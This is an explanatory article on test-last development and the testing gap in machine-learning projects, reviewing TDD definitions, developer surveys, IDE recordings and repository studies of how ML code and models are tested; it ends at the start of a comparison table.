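# Test-last development and the testing gap in machine-learning software engineering

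## What test-last development is and why a learned model is hard to test

Test-last development is the practice of writing a program's code before its tests. The opposite order, test-first development, has had advocates since the 1990s, but in surveys of conventional software teams, most programmers still write the code first, if they write tests at all. The distinction is harder to apply to machine learning because the central part of the product is a model that an algorithm fits to examples, and nobody has written down what the model should do with each input. To determine whether a machine-learning team tests last, one must first specify which part of the system the tests are for.

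For example, a company that receives thousands of customer-support messages a day might want software to send each one to the right team: billing, deliveries, returns, technical support or account security. It could train a model on past messages that staff have sorted by hand.

### Tests, and the order in which programmers write them

A software test runs software on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025) sorts tests by how much of the software they cover. A unit test exercises one small piece of code, such as the function that strips "Re: " from a subject line. An integration test runs several pieces together. For example, it might pass a message through the cleaning code and the model, then check that the output is a team name the ticketing software accepts. A system test covers the whole product, from the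 customer pressing "send" to the message appearing in a queue. A system test run by users or the client is called an acceptance test. Most developers put most of their effort into unit tests, which are the easiest to automate. Kästner sees a parallel in machine learning, where most testing covers a single model in isolation from its product.

None of this settles the order of work. Three lines of Python can hold a function and its unit test:

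```python
def strip_reply(subject):
    return subject.removeprefix("Re: ")
assert strip_reply("Re: Lost parcel") == "Lost parcel"
```

A test-last programmer writes the function in the first two lines and then the test in the third. A test-first programmer starts with the test, which fails because the function does not exist yet, and then writes the function to make it pass. The finished file is the same either way, so a reader cannot tell from it which was written first.

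The size of each step is a separate matter. It shows as soon as the function has to do a second thing, such as stripping "Fwd: ":

| Way of working | Order of the steps |
|---|---|
| Test-last | code for both prefixes; tests for both |
| Incremental test-last | code for "Re: "; its test; code for "Fwd: "; its test |
| Test-first, in one batch | tests for both prefixes; code for both |
| Test-driven development (TDD) | failing test for "Re: "; code that passes it; clean-up; failing test for "Fwd: "; code that passes both tests; clean-up |

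The last two rows are easy to confuse. Beck's *Canon TDD* gives five steps for the method he popularised: list the cases the code should handle, turn exactly one into a runnable test, change the code until that test and all earlier ones pass, tidy the code if needed, and repeat until the list is empty. He considers it a mistake to turn the whole list into tests at the start, because the first piece of code may force a rethink that spoils the remaining tests. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) adds that a test prepared before the code shows only the order of the work, not that anyone ran the test and saw it fail for the relevant reason.

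*A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues, 2016) analysed 82 records of programming tasks by 39 professionals, who used TDD for some tasks and incremental test-last development for others. Short, steady cycles were associated with better code and faster work, while the order of test and code had no important influence. The data came from training workshops with small tasks, so these findings are not conclusive. But any study that compares TDD with test-last work done in one big batch changes both step size and order, so it can't separate their effects.

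The order of coding and testing could still matter, since *Causal Factors, Benefits and Challenges of Test-Driven Development* describes test-last tests as a way to verify and validate existing features.

A 2021 practitioner study contrasts test-last development with test-driven development (TDD), where planning the test is the first coding task. When the feature already runs, a hurried programmer can paste its output into the test as the expected value. The test then shows only that the code reproduces that output, whether or not it is correct. Beck lists this copying as a mistake because it removes the double check.

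### Four parts, and only some have a specification

A machine-learning system has four parts: the data, the training code, the trained model and the software around the model. For the message router, the data are past messages, each labeled with the team that staff chose for it. The training code cleans those messages and runs the fitting algorithm, which produces the model, a file of numbers. The surrounding software receives live messages, calls the model and places each message in a queue.

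*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes a system as a tuple $c = (k, d, f, \theta, p, e)$, where $k$ is the version of the code, $d$ is a snapshot of the data, $f$ is the definitions of the features computed from the data, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $p$ is any prompts, and $e$ is the environment the system runs in. Behaviour is a function $B(c)$ of the whole tuple, so the same code with a different data snapshot is a different system. A team that reruns its tests only when the code changes will miss the difference.

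The training code and the surrounding software can have ordinary specifications, such as that the cleaning step never drops a message or that an empty message goes to a person. Complete specifications are rare even in conventional software, as Kästner points out; programmers get by with vague ones. The data can be only partly specified. A rule can require that every row contain some text and exactly one of five team names, but it can't establish whether "returns" was the right label for a rambling complaint about a broken kettle, or whether last year's messages resemble next year's.

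A trained model has no specification for individual inputs. Kästner compares a function that computes the next calendar date with one that transcribes speech. A single wrong date is a bug, but the description of the transcription function gives only its purpose and leaves open what counts as good enough. "Send each message to the right team" leaves this open too. People use machine learning because they cannot write the rules down, so a more diligent team could not have supplied the missing specification.

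The boundary between the model and its surroundings also affects who can test what. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) groups the trained model with the pipeline that prepares its live inputs, and separates both from the larger product. A model developer can check whether the router stays within a memory or response-time limit, if someone tells them the limit, but cannot check alone whether it will interfere with other programs on the same server.

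### The test oracle problem

A test needs a way to tell whether an output is right, which testers call the test oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define it as a function $D$ that takes a record $a$ of inputs and observed responses and returns true or false, though for some records it gives no answer. They compare it with an ideal oracle $G$ that always gives the right verdict. $D$ is sound if $D(a) \Rightarrow G(a)$, meaning it accepts nothing wrong, and complete if $G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$, meaning it accepts everything right.

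For `strip_reply`, the oracle is an equality check. For the router, it is usually the label that an employee once chose. If a customer writes "You charged me twice for a parcel that never came", either billing or deliveries could deal with it. If the label is "billing", a test that compares the model's answer with the label will reject "deliveries", so the oracle is incomplete. If the employee chose "returns" by mistake, the oracle is also unsound, because the test will accept a wrong answer. The difficulty of telling right behaviour from wrong for a given input is called the test oracle problem. Partial oracles help. One example is a metamorphic relation, a rule such as "changing the customer's name should not change the team". Barr and colleagues note that where partial oracles are not enough, a person has to judge the output, and that person's time costs money.

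Researchers disagree about whether a model can have bugs at all. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, defines a machine-learning bug as any imperfection that causes a mismatch between existing and required conditions. Kästner would drop the term "model bug" and ask how well a model fits its purpose, since a single wrong prediction is no reason to reject it. Much of this dispute is about whether the requirement applies to each prediction or to the model's overall behavior. Nobody expects a message router to get every message right, but it can fail a requirement such as "at least 90% correct, and no report of a stolen account goes to returns". The definition in Zhang and colleagues applies only once somebody has written such a requirement.

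### Chance and data

Kästner rejects randomness as the reason learned models are hard to test, because most trained models give the same output every time for the same input, and running them again doesn't help anyone find the right answer. This is true of a simple router, but less so of products built on language models, which often sample their replies.

Randomness enters the router earlier, during training. Cannavale, Pontillo and colleagues, in *Understanding Machine Learning Testing in Practice*, trace it to random starting values, the sampling of data and the way hardware executes the calculations. As a result, the same code and data can yield different models. Two training runs might each produce a model that correctly routes 900 of the 1,000 messages in a held-out test set, the labelled examples that the team kept out of training. Yet each model may get fifty messages right that the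 other gets wrong. A unit test that checks one of those hundred messages can pass with the first model and fail with the second, even though nobody has changed the code.

The average hides all of this, and it can also hide real faults. *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, a study of models that predict how a scene will develop, measures one such case.

In that study (2026), fixing a fault raised accuracy from 48.3% to 48.5%, so a check on accuracy alone would have passed both the faulty and repaired versions.

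Zhang and colleagues observe that new data can change a model's core behaviour, though they do not normally change that of a conventional program. If the team adds 500 billing messages to fix a weakness in billing, the retrained model may start to misroute returns. The fault is also hard to locate from a low score, because the data, the training code and the underlying library can all contribute to it. Each piece may pass its unit tests even when the pieces perform badly together.

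Alenezi points out that a system that was acceptable at release can become unacceptable because the world has changed, even if nothing inside the system has. For example, the company might start selling subscriptions, and customers would then write about "my plan", a phrase that appears nowhere in the training data. Every test of the surrounding software would still pass.

### Testing is different from evaluation

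Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, distinguish software testing from evaluation, which people often confuse. Testing checks whether a system works as intended, and whether it still does after a change. Evaluation measures how well the system performs, usually as a score on a set of tasks. A router that scores 92% accuracy in an evaluation might still send every message typed in capitals to technical support, if few customers in the held-out set type that way. Cannavale and colleagues similarly point out that an image classifier's good held-out score does not establish that its predictions hold when the brightness changes.

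Hasan and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented home assistant. When a user says that it is too dark to read, the assistant turns on the lights. The supplier then updates the underlying model without notice, and the assistant sometimes asks whether the user would like a lamp on instead. Both responses are reasonable in conversation, so an evaluation of conversational quality could score them equally. To distinguish them, the developer would need a test that checks for the intended action, but does not have one.

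An evaluation becomes a test, though, when someone decides which scores are unacceptable. Kästner gives an example that ends with `assert accuracy > 0.9`, so the test fails if accuracy is 0.9 or lower. Alenezi expresses such a decision as a dataset and a set of metrics $m_j$, each with a threshold $\tau_j$. Because results on a finite dataset can be misleading, he adds a limit $\delta$ on the probability of accepting a system that actually falls short. Together, the metric, dataset, threshold and required confidence form a pass criterion.

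The testing gap is the difference between what known methods could test and what teams do test. A team that never checks whether a customer's name affects the routing, for example, has skipped something it could have tested in an afternoon. Cannavale and colleagues found that open-source projects rarely use metamorphic testing, despite its prominence in research. Some untested behaviour lies outside the gap. If no one can say which team should get the message about the double charge, no known method can test whether the model routed it correctly.

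### "Test-last" hides three questions

For `strip_reply`, asking whether the programmer tested last is one question. For the router it is three, and the answers can differ.

1. When does the team write the tests for its code? This covers the cleaning functions and the queueing software, and it is the same question that surveys put to conventional programmers.
2. When does it fix the pass criteria? A team can agree on them before training, or look at the first scores and then decide that they will do. Holding out a test set before training is a form of test-first work, but it leaves the threshold open.
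3. When does it write behavioural tests, each of which checks one named thing, such as whether a typo changes the chosen team? A team could derive these from its requirements before it trains anything. Kästner says that in practice they often come from studying wrong predictions, and therefore after a model exists. That is a textbook author's judgement and not a count.

Suppose the router's team agrees in January that the model must get 90% of 2,000 held-out messages right, and trains it in February. In March the cleaning code crashes, and the team writes its first unit tests. In June, after complaints from customers who type in capitals, the team writes its first behavioural test. If a survey asked the team's members whether they write tests before or after the code, they would truthfully answer "after", but that answer would not show that they set the pass criterion before training the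 model.

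## When conventional software teams write their tests

The evidence that programmers write tests after the code comes mainly from surveys of conventional software teams, several of them led by Vahid Garousi. It supports the general claim but no particular percentage. Recordings of programmers at work suggest that many of them hardly touched tests at all.

### What programmers report

In 2010, 246 Canadian practitioners answered a questionnaire about how they tested. *A survey of software testing practices in Canada* (Garousi and Zhi, 2013) concluded that test-last development was "still dominating" and that only a few companies were trying TDD. Garousi later asked similar questions in Turkey. *A Survey of Software Engineering Practices in Turkey* (Garousi, Coşkunçay and colleagues, 2014) found test-last development much more popular than TDD among 202 software engineers, as in Canada. *Türkiye’deki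 Yazılım Test Uygulamaları Anketi* (Garousi, Coşkunçay and colleagues) found the same among 163 engineers. The same four researchers collected both sets of Turkish answers in 2013, so the samples probably overlap and should count as one piece of evidence.

The Turkish survey question doesn't yield a single percentage of engineers who test last. It covered when in the development life cycle engineers tested, and they rated TDD and test-last development separately, each on a five-point scale from "never" to "always". Any percentage therefore depends on which ratings count as testing last. Engineers could give both approaches a high rating, and the correlation between the two ratings was only −0.17, so those who often tested last were only slightly less likely to use TDD. Seventeen respondents always tested last and never used TDD, four never did either, and one claimed to always do both.

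It is also unclear which tests the engineers had in mind. On a scale where 5 means "always", the group of 163 rated system testing 4.0 and unit testing 3.2. In the group of 202, 53% used the waterfall model, in which testing is a separate phase after development. An engineer at a company using that model could truthfully report test-last development even if every programmer there wrote unit tests first. The sample was also lopsided, because 60% of the 163 worked in Ankara and the researchers recruited mostly through their own contacts.

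In an earlier study, *A Replicated Survey of Software Testing Practices*, Garousi and Varma questioned 53 practitioners in Alberta, Canada, in 2009. They asked about the kinds of tests practitioners ran, how they designed them and how they managed the work, but not whether they wrote tests before code. The answers show how informal testing could be. Almost all companies (96%) did unit testing, but 90% of respondents relied on the tester's skill and intuition to find test cases, and 29% had no formal way to decide when to stop testing.

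Ambysoft, a website on agile methods, surveyed agile teams, which work in short iterations, and reported that "test-after still dominates" when developers test their own code. These teams are the most likely to write tests first, since TDD developed among them. Test-first work was slightly more common in developer testing than in acceptance testing. Garousi and Varma also describe a 2008 survey by Scott Ambler of 121 people from mailing lists devoted to TDD and Extreme Programming, an agile method. Even these respondents combined TDD with other checks, including testing at the end of the life cycle.

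### What programmers do

The accuracy of survey answers about testing depends on the respondent's memory and candour. For *When, How, and Why Developers (Do Not) Test in Their IDEs*, Beller, Gousios and colleagues (2015) checked such answers by recording developers at work. Their plug-in for an integrated development environment (IDE), the program in which developers write, run and debug code, logged each time a developer read, edited or ran a test. It was used by 416 developers over five months.

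*Developer Testing in the IDE* (Beller, Gousios and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to 2,443 developers and four IDEs over two and a half years, covering about 161 years of working time. The larger dataset contains the smaller one, so its figures replace the earlier ones and do not independently confirm them.

Most participants also answered questions when they registered a project, which allows a direct comparison:

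| Subject | What developers said | What the plug-ins recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | The project has them | Test activity in 43% of the projects with this answer |
| TDD | The project uses it (574 projects) | TDD in 47 of the 574 |
| Share of coding time spent on tests | 49% on average | 28% on average |

Across all 3,508 projects, including those whose developers made no claim, the share with any test activity was also 43%. Opening a file with "Test" in its name was enough to count as test activity. Only 17% of projects had tests that the IDE could run. In those projects, developers ran a test in 8% of their sessions, and averaged 15 runs when they did. Other percentages in the study imply that about 365 of the 2,443 developers, or 15%, ran any test in the IDE.

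Developers who run no tests in the IDE may still test elsewhere, since some teams send each change to a shared server that runs the tests. Beller and colleagues give the example of developers of the Eclipse IDE, who leave its user interface tests to such a server because running them locally would make their machines unusable. Among Java projects that used one popular testing server, 69% had tests. Many participants also contributed little data, so the plug-ins had little chance to record any testing they did. When Beller and colleagues took equal samples from the 181 most active users, the share of projects with test activity rose to 58%.

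The researchers advertised their main plug-in as a way for developers to get reports on their own testing, so it probably attracted people who cared about testing. They argue that the study therefore overstates how much developers test. That is plausible for work inside the IDE, but it doesn't make up for the tests the study missed because they ran elsewhere.

Beller and colleagues looked for TDD by searching each session's sequence of edits and test runs for a pattern. In the strict version, a test passes, the developer edits the test, the test fails, the developer edits the code, and the test passes again. For the message router's `strip_reply` function, a developer would start with a passing test for "Re: ", add a check for "Fwd: ", see the test fail, change the function, and see the test pass. Only 43 developers (1.7%) ever produced this sequence. The lenient version does not require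 the first passing run and allows some code edits while the developer is still writing the test, because a Java test that refers to a missing class will not compile. It matched 136 developers (5.6%), 16 of whom worked this way for more than a fifth of their recorded activity. Among the 181 most active users, 6% matched the strict version and 22% matched the lenient one.

These figures may still overstate the use of TDD, because Beller and colleagues counted the clean-up step as TDD, and a recorder cannot easily distinguish a clean-up from any other edit that leaves the tests passing. Even the developer who used TDD most had one session that was 69% TDD and many with none.

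The pattern only separates TDD from everything else, so the other 98% do not necessarily test last. They include developers who wrote a batch of tests before the code, developers who wrote tests afterwards, and developers who wrote none. On these numbers, those who wrote none could easily be the largest group.

Projects' change histories give better evidence about order. Beller and colleagues cite two studies of these histories, led by Zaidman and by Marsavina. The studies found that developers write tests in phases, after long stretches of writing production code, which amounts to test-last development in large steps. But the histories don't show the order when a developer writes a test, then the code, and commits both together.

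The measured share of time spent on tests, about a quarter, is fairly reliable for work inside the IDE. It averaged 28% across projects and was 26% in equal samples from active users. Tests took only 11% of all recorded hours combined, because a few heavy users who rarely tested dominate that total.

The finding that developers believe testing takes half their time is less certain. Developers gave their estimate with a slider that started at 50%, and the average answer was 49%. They had to move the slider before they could continue, but the starting point can still bias answers towards it. Other surveys without that slider produced lower numbers. In Alberta, respondents put testing at an average of 29.9% of the work before release, and Garousi and Zhi found that most Canadian firms spent less than 40% of their development effort on it. These surveys covered whole teams rather than one developer's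 coding time, so they don't refute the 49%, but they make it risky to claim that developers in general believe they spend half their time testing.

### Why they test little, or late

*A Survey on What Developers Think About Testing* (Straubinger and Fraser, 2023) asked 284 professionals, recruited through a paid survey platform, how much they tested and how much they wanted to. More than 80% spent less than 40% of their working time on testing, and more than 44% spent less than 20%. Even so, about 60% thought their project was tested well enough. Most (58%) preferred writing code to writing tests.

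The respondents disagreed about what should change. Some 42% wanted to test more, about a third wanted to test less, and about a quarter were content. (One passage of the paper swaps the last two figures, but its count of 66 contented developers fits this reading.) Straubinger and Fraser sorted the free-text explanations into categories. These were the most common:

| Why test more | Mentions | Why test less | Mentions |
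|---|---|---|---|
| Find more problems and unusual cases | 37 | Prefer coding, dislike testing | 70 |
| Ensure or improve quality | 35 | No working test process or infrastructure | 30 |
| Like testing their own and colleagues' code | 17 | More important work, deadlines | 21 |
| Cheaper maintenance | 15 | Testing is boring or repetitive | 19 |
| Satisfaction in showing that their code works | 9 | Lack of testing skills | 15 |

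Dislike leads by a wide margin, but part of it seems to be aimed at manual testing. Of the respondents, 56% tested by hand and only 24% wanted to. For unit tests the two figures were almost the same, at 52% and 49%. Some who called testing boring were describing clicking through the same screens after every new version. Nearly 60% also said they would test more if their company valued testing more.

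These are reasons for testing little. Straubinger and Fraser did not ask whether developers write tests before or after the code, and a developer who dislikes testing could skip it, put it off or get it out of the way first. Still, several of the reasons would affect tests more when they are left until last, because an approaching deadline puts unfinished work at risk.

Researchers have offered two competing explanations for why developers avoid TDD in particular. Garousi and colleagues inferred from its low use in Turkey that most practitioners were unaware of its advantages, and recommended success stories from IBM and Microsoft. Beller and colleagues think ignorance is an unlikely cause, given how many books, courses and videos cover the method. They suggest that developers may have looked at the conflicting evidence and decided against TDD, or may find it awkward, since graphical interfaces,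 for instance, are hard to build test-first. Some developers told them that a piece of code "simply cannot be wrong", or that they already knew how a test run would turn out. Neither group measured what developers knew about TDD, so neither explanation has direct support. The Turkish inference is weaker, because developers who had tried TDD and dropped it would give the same answer as those who had never heard of it.

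### Whether the order matters

Few people write the test first, although there is a good case for doing so. The programmer can then see the test fail for the expected reason, which confirms that it can detect the missing behaviour. A test that has only ever passed might be checking nothing. Writing the test first also rules out copying the expected value from the code's output, and it makes the programmer decide how other code will call the function before getting absorbed in how it works.

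A careful test-last programmer can get some of this too, for example by breaking the function on purpose to see whether the test fails. Deciding early how to call the function can also backfire because, as Beller and colleagues point out, the programmer doesn't yet know what the implementation will need. They cite an experiment by Romano and colleagues in which developers found the failing-test step especially hard and demotivating.

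Studies disagree on whether TDD helps. Beller and colleagues describe three with favourable results. In one, by Erdogmus, TDD led to more tests and higher productivity. In a case study at IBM, defects fell and productivity stayed the same. In a later study at IBM and Microsoft, by some of the same researchers, defects fell sharply but productivity fell too. Beller and colleagues say a seemingly equal number of studies found that TDD had no benefit or was harmful.

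Both industrial studies found fewer defects with TDD, though they differ over its cost. The drop in defects supports TDD as a package, which might be all a manager deciding whether to introduce it needs to know. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of writing tests first, because a team that takes up TDD may also start working in smaller steps, cleaning up code more often and writing tests for code that previously had none. Any of these changes could reduce defects.

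The measured benefit of TDD depends just as much on the control group. TDD will probably show a large benefit when compared with a team that wrote hardly any tests, and a small one when compared with a team that tested every small change right after making it, even if TDD works equally well in both cases. A review that averages the two results won't accurately describe either comparison.

Studies also disagree because the people in their "TDD" groups may not have practiced it. Only 47 of the 574 projects whose developers claimed to use TDD showed it in the recordings. Romano and colleagues found that both novices and experts applied TDD superficially, even in a laboratory experiment devoted to it, and cleaned up their code less often than the method requires. Experimenters who tell people to use TDD without checking that they do are measuring the effect of the instruction rather than the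 effect of TDD. Beller and colleagues suspect that studies conflict partly because TDD has no agreed formal definition, and they offer their edit-and-run pattern as one.

Differences in experience can also distort comparisons between TDD and test-last development. Of the 43 developers who followed strict TDD, 23 reported seven to ten years of programming, while 69% of all participants had less than three. If TDD users in an ordinary company write better code, the reason could be that they are more experienced. Unlike surveys, experiments can deal with this problem by randomly assigning developers to the two methods or having the same people use both.

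The analysis by Fucci and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of the order in which tests and code are written. It linked better results to short, steady steps and not to order, which gives reason to doubt that order explains most of TDD's reported benefits but doesn't prove that order never matters. Small workshop tasks cannot show whether a good set of tests helps years later, when somebody else has to change the code. Comparing TDD with incremental test-last development also cannot show whether people who put off tests end up not writing them, because both methods require tests.

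### What a fair comparison has to separate

Three different habits can be called "testing last": writing each test after its code, working in large steps, and never getting round to writing the tests. To distinguish them, a study would need at least four groups of programmers, all given the same tasks and the same time for clean-up.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| TDD against incremental test-last, with steps of equal size | Order |
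| Incremental test-last against test-last in one batch | Size of the steps, and with it the delay before each test |
| Test-last in one batch against no tests | Whether there are tests at all |

Comparing TDD with whatever a company did before may mix all three effects.

Suppose a team has ten features to build, each needing three hours of coding and one hour of testing, and the project ends after 32 hours instead of the planned 40. A team using TDD delivers eight features, all tested. A team that writes all the code first spends 30 hours coding and has two left for testing, so it delivers ten features, only two of them tested. If a researcher compares only the tested features, the test-last team may look just as good, because the comparison leaves out its eight untested features and any bugs in them.

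An incremental test-last team would also have delivered eight tested features. In this example, the tests are missing because of the size of the steps, not the order. Order could still matter, because a programmer who writes tests last may be tempted to skip the test once the feature works, whereas a programmer using TDD has already written it. Beller and colleagues recorded a great deal of work without tests, but their data cannot show how much of it began with a plan to write the tests later.

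## How much of a machine-learning project is tested

Most studies of testing in machine-learning projects count test files in public repositories, the online folders where projects keep their code and its history, whereas Beller and colleagues recorded programmers at work. The repository studies find tests in 32% to 77% of projects, depending mainly on which projects they pick. Among popular projects, about four in ten test the model or the code that trains it. Nearly half of the files containing those tests do little more than check that the code runs.

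### How many projects have any tests

*Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) covered 9,129 deep-learning projects from Papers With Code, a site that links research papers to their code. All of them used the TensorFlow library. Only 2,878 (32%) had a Python file with "test" in its name or path. *Testing in the Evolving World of DL Systems* (Ali, Riganelli and Mariani, 2024) found test files in 232 of 300 deep-learning projects (77%), though its conclusion gives the looser figure of "over 65%".

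The two samples have little in common. Ali and colleagues took the 100 most-starred projects for each of three deep-learning libraries (a star is a user's bookmark). They excluded tutorials, collections of examples, abandoned projects and anything with fewer than 100 saved changes. Wang and colleagues applied no such filters, so their sample probably includes a lot of code that a researcher published with a paper and never updated.

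In software generally, popular projects are much more likely to contain tests. In *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?*, a study of projects that AI wrote with little human review, Hora, Montandon and Petrillo (2026) also looked for test files in other GitHub projects for comparison. They found them in 57% of projects in a group with few stars and in 88% to 95% of projects in the most-starred groups. But in Wang and colleagues' sample, stars and tests were only weakly correlated (0.10), so excluding one-off research code may matter as much as popularity.

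Both deep-learning studies identified tests mainly by file name, so the gap between their figures comes more from how they selected projects than from how they defined "tested". The definition still affects what each figure means. Wang and colleagues call their 32% "unit tested", but in machine learning `test.py` is also a common name for a script that scores a model on its held-out test set. Of their 2,878 projects, 440 used unittest, Python's standard testing framework, and 284 used pytest, a popular alternative. The most common "testing frameworks" they list are NumPy and TensorFlow, which deep-learning scripts import for many reasons besides testing. TensorFlow does have its own testing functions, so the share of projects with real unit tests could be between about 5% and 32%.

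Stricter definitions also shrink the figure from Ali and colleagues:

| What counts as testing | Projects | Share of the 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Any test file | 232 | 77% |
| A test that exercises the model | 128 | 43% |
| A recognisable unit test | 110 | 37% |
| A GitHub workflow that runs tests automatically | 54 | 18% |

The unit-test row is uncertain because the paper's figures for the three libraries add up to 134 projects, not 110. Developers' own labels are also unreliable. Trautsch and Grabowski, in *Are there any Unit Tests?*, compared the tests in ten Python projects, two of them for machine learning, with two standard definitions of a unit test and found that developers had written fewer unit tests than they thought.

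### Which parts the tests reach

In a sample of 363 projects with tests, Wang and colleagues found that more than 70% of the unit tests covered network layers or utility functions, such as those that load data. Developers rarely tested loss functions, which measure how wrong a model's predictions are during training, or optimizers, which adjust the model to reduce that loss. Half of the test files checked inputs and outputs, such as whether a layer returned an array of the right shape.

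Wang and colleagues suggest that developers skip testing loss functions because they usually call one from an established library, whose own developers have tested it. That is reasonable, but the library's tests don't catch a developer using the function wrongly. One developer's model for predicting match results showed zero loss and 100% accuracy from the start. The model had a single output $z$, and the chosen loss function first converts outputs into shares that add up to 1. With one output, that share is $e^z/e^z = 1$ whatever the value of $z$, so the loss is always $-\log 1 = 0$. The library worked correctly and nothing crashed. A test that the loss is above zero for a wrong prediction would have caught the mistake.

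*A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (2024) covers a broader set of software, with 2,928 systems according to the research group's page, *Study of ML-Enabled Software Systems*. Only 33% had at least one unit test. In systems with test files, unit tests directly called a median of 6% of all functions. The tests run more code than this figure suggests, because the functions they call may call others. In the sample of Ali and colleagues, 69 projects displayed a coverage report, which shows how much of the code runs during testing. Of these, 46 reported at least 80% coverage, but teams with poor coverage have little reason to display it.

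In *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2023) read the tests of 11 projects by hand to find out what each test was for, which isn't clear from file names and function calls. They identified 17 properties that developers tested, but only a few, including correctness, consistency and efficiency, came up often. Tests for bias were rare, and tests for security and privacy were rarer. Much of the testing focused on model training and the preparation of input features. A sample of 11 projects is too small to establish how common these patterns are.

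### What tests of models check

Cannavale and colleagues tried to classify tests by purpose on a larger scale. They started with a catalogue of 3,257 machine-learning projects and kept the 1,852 that trained their own models. They then required at least 100 stars, at least 100 commits and activity since May 2020, which left 398 repositories.

A scoring rule based on file names and contents selected 5,429 candidate files. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified each file as testing machine learning or not, and checked its own classifications. It accepted 2,018 files from 146 repositories.

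The other 252 repositories may still have ordinary tests for their other code. The 146 are 37% of the sample, close to the 43% of projects in which Ali and colleagues found tests of the model. The two studies used different methods on similarly popular projects, so about four in ten is probably a fair estimate for such projects.

In a hand-checked sample, the scoring rule and the language model together found about 34 of the 48 machine-learning test files. About 31% of the files that the language model accepted were not machine-learning tests, which suggests that roughly 600 of the 2,018 selected files don't belong.

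A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then gave each file one label for its dominant type of test:

| Dominant type | What it checks | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke test | The code runs without crashing | 933 | 46.2% |
| Rule-based check | Results follow fixed rules or match a stored reference | 369 | 18.3% |
| Black-box test | Outputs suit the inputs, without a look inside the model | 210 | 10.4% |
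| Domain-specific test | The model handles cases that an expert chose | 174 | 8.6% |
| Metamorphic test | Outputs change, or stay the same, as a rule predicts | 67 | 3.3% |

Fuzz testing, which feeds a program random inputs, was dominant in four files. Adversarial testing, which uses inputs altered to fool the model, was dominant in one. Measures of how much of a neural network the tests activate are a popular research topic, but they did not appear.

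Cannavale and colleagues labelled 35 files themselves and agreed with the model on 17. They regard the other 18 as different but plausible readings, and expect individual errors to have little effect on the totals. But they also report that the model repeatedly assigned a narrower label than they did, such as "rule-based check" for a test they considered white-box (one that looks inside the model being tested). A consistent bias like this doesn't average out as random errors would, so the shares of neighbouring categories are unreliable.

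The term "smoke test" covers some tests that check more than whether the code runs. One of the paper's examples, from the chemistry library DeepChem, trains a model on a small dataset and fails unless the model's score reaches 0.9, so it also checks whether the model can learn.

The conclusion that metamorphic testing is rare is safer than the exact figure of 3.3%. If the model had missed four out of every five files that use it, the true share would still be about 17%. The check on 35 files is too small to show how many the model missed, because at a rate of 3.3% a sample that size would contain about one such file.

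### What practitioners say they use

Cannavale and colleagues also surveyed 100 practitioners through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Most worked in industry (64%) or at startups (15%). Respondents reported whether they knew each method and how often they used it.

| Method | Share of test files | Know it | Use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke testing | 46.2% | 94% | 84% |
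| Black-box testing | 10.4% | 97% | 84% |
| Metamorphic testing | 3.3% | 94% | 75% |
| Adversarial testing | 1 file | 91% | 59% |

The survey may overstate how many practitioners use metamorphic testing, which three-quarters of respondents reported using but which hardly appears in code. The lowest answer above "never" was "rarely", defined as about once a month, so someone who had tried the method once would have had to choose between the two. The researchers had also screened out 170 people for lack of relevant knowledge or experience. If none of those 170 used metamorphic testing, the share among all 270 would be 28%.

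The two columns also count different things. Suppose the message router's repository has 20 test files, and one of them checks that changing a customer's name doesn't change the chosen team. The router's developer can truthfully report using metamorphic testing, even though only 5% of the test files use it. Cannavale and colleagues don't report how many repositories the 67 metamorphic files came from. It could be as many as 67, or 46% of the 146 repositories with machine-learning tests.

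The survey and the repositories also cover different populations. Someone at a bank, for example, may run metamorphic tests every week on private code, or run them by hand without saving anything.

Overclaiming probably plays a part too. Recordings by Beller and colleagues showed that developers often claim to use TDD when their work shows no trace of it. The adversarial figures give more reason for suspicion, since one file can belong to only one repository, however one counts. Although 59% of respondents said they used adversarial testing, only 29% had heard of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a well-known library for it, and about half of those had never used it. Respondents who do adversarial testing without the library may write their own attacks, or they may call any test with difficult inputs "adversarial".

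The file count also seems unreliable. The model labelled only one of the 2,018 files as adversarial, but the files import TextAttack, another library for adversarial attacks, 43 times.

The differences in counting and population could explain much of the gap for metamorphic testing, even if nobody exaggerated, but they explain less of the gap for adversarial testing. Measuring exaggeration would require comparing respondents' answers with their own code, which this survey could not do.

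The survey also asked what makes testing hard. Most respondents agreed that exhaustive testing takes too much computing (78%), that clear test oracles are missing (77%) and that models behave unpredictably from run to run (59%). One complained of stakeholders "expecting a clear pass/fail result". A separate question asked why people rarely or never used specialised testing tools:

| Reason | Respondents |
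|---|---|
| Prefer custom checks with tools they already use | 40% |
| Poor fit with their languages, frameworks or infrastructure | 36% |
| Lack of support from the organisation | 34% |
| Too much effort or cost to integrate | 30% |
| Not aware of suitable tools | 18% |

Cannavale and colleagues conclude that practitioners avoid these tools by choice, not out of ignorance. The answers only partly support this, because 67% of respondents had never heard of Giskard, one of the tools in the survey. People who don't know what a tool does can still say they prefer their own checks. The question was also about tools, so the answers don't explain why the methods themselves are rare. A developer can write a metamorphic test with pytest and NumPy, and the team behind the language library GluonNLP wrote one with NumPy.

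### Compared with conventional open-source projects

Estimates for open-source software in general vary even more than those for machine learning. *A Large-Scale Study on the Usage of Testing Patterns* (2017) found test files in 17% of about 82,000 projects. The share was 8% among very small projects and, by subtraction, about 36% among those larger than "small". Ali and colleagues cite Kochhar and colleagues, who found tests in 62% of more than 20,000 "non-trivial" projects, and Silva and colleagues, who put test adoption among Python projects at 37.5%. For machine learning, they cite Santos (2023), who found that 65% of more than 290 Python projects used a testing library.

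| Type of project | Machine learning | General |
|---|---|---|
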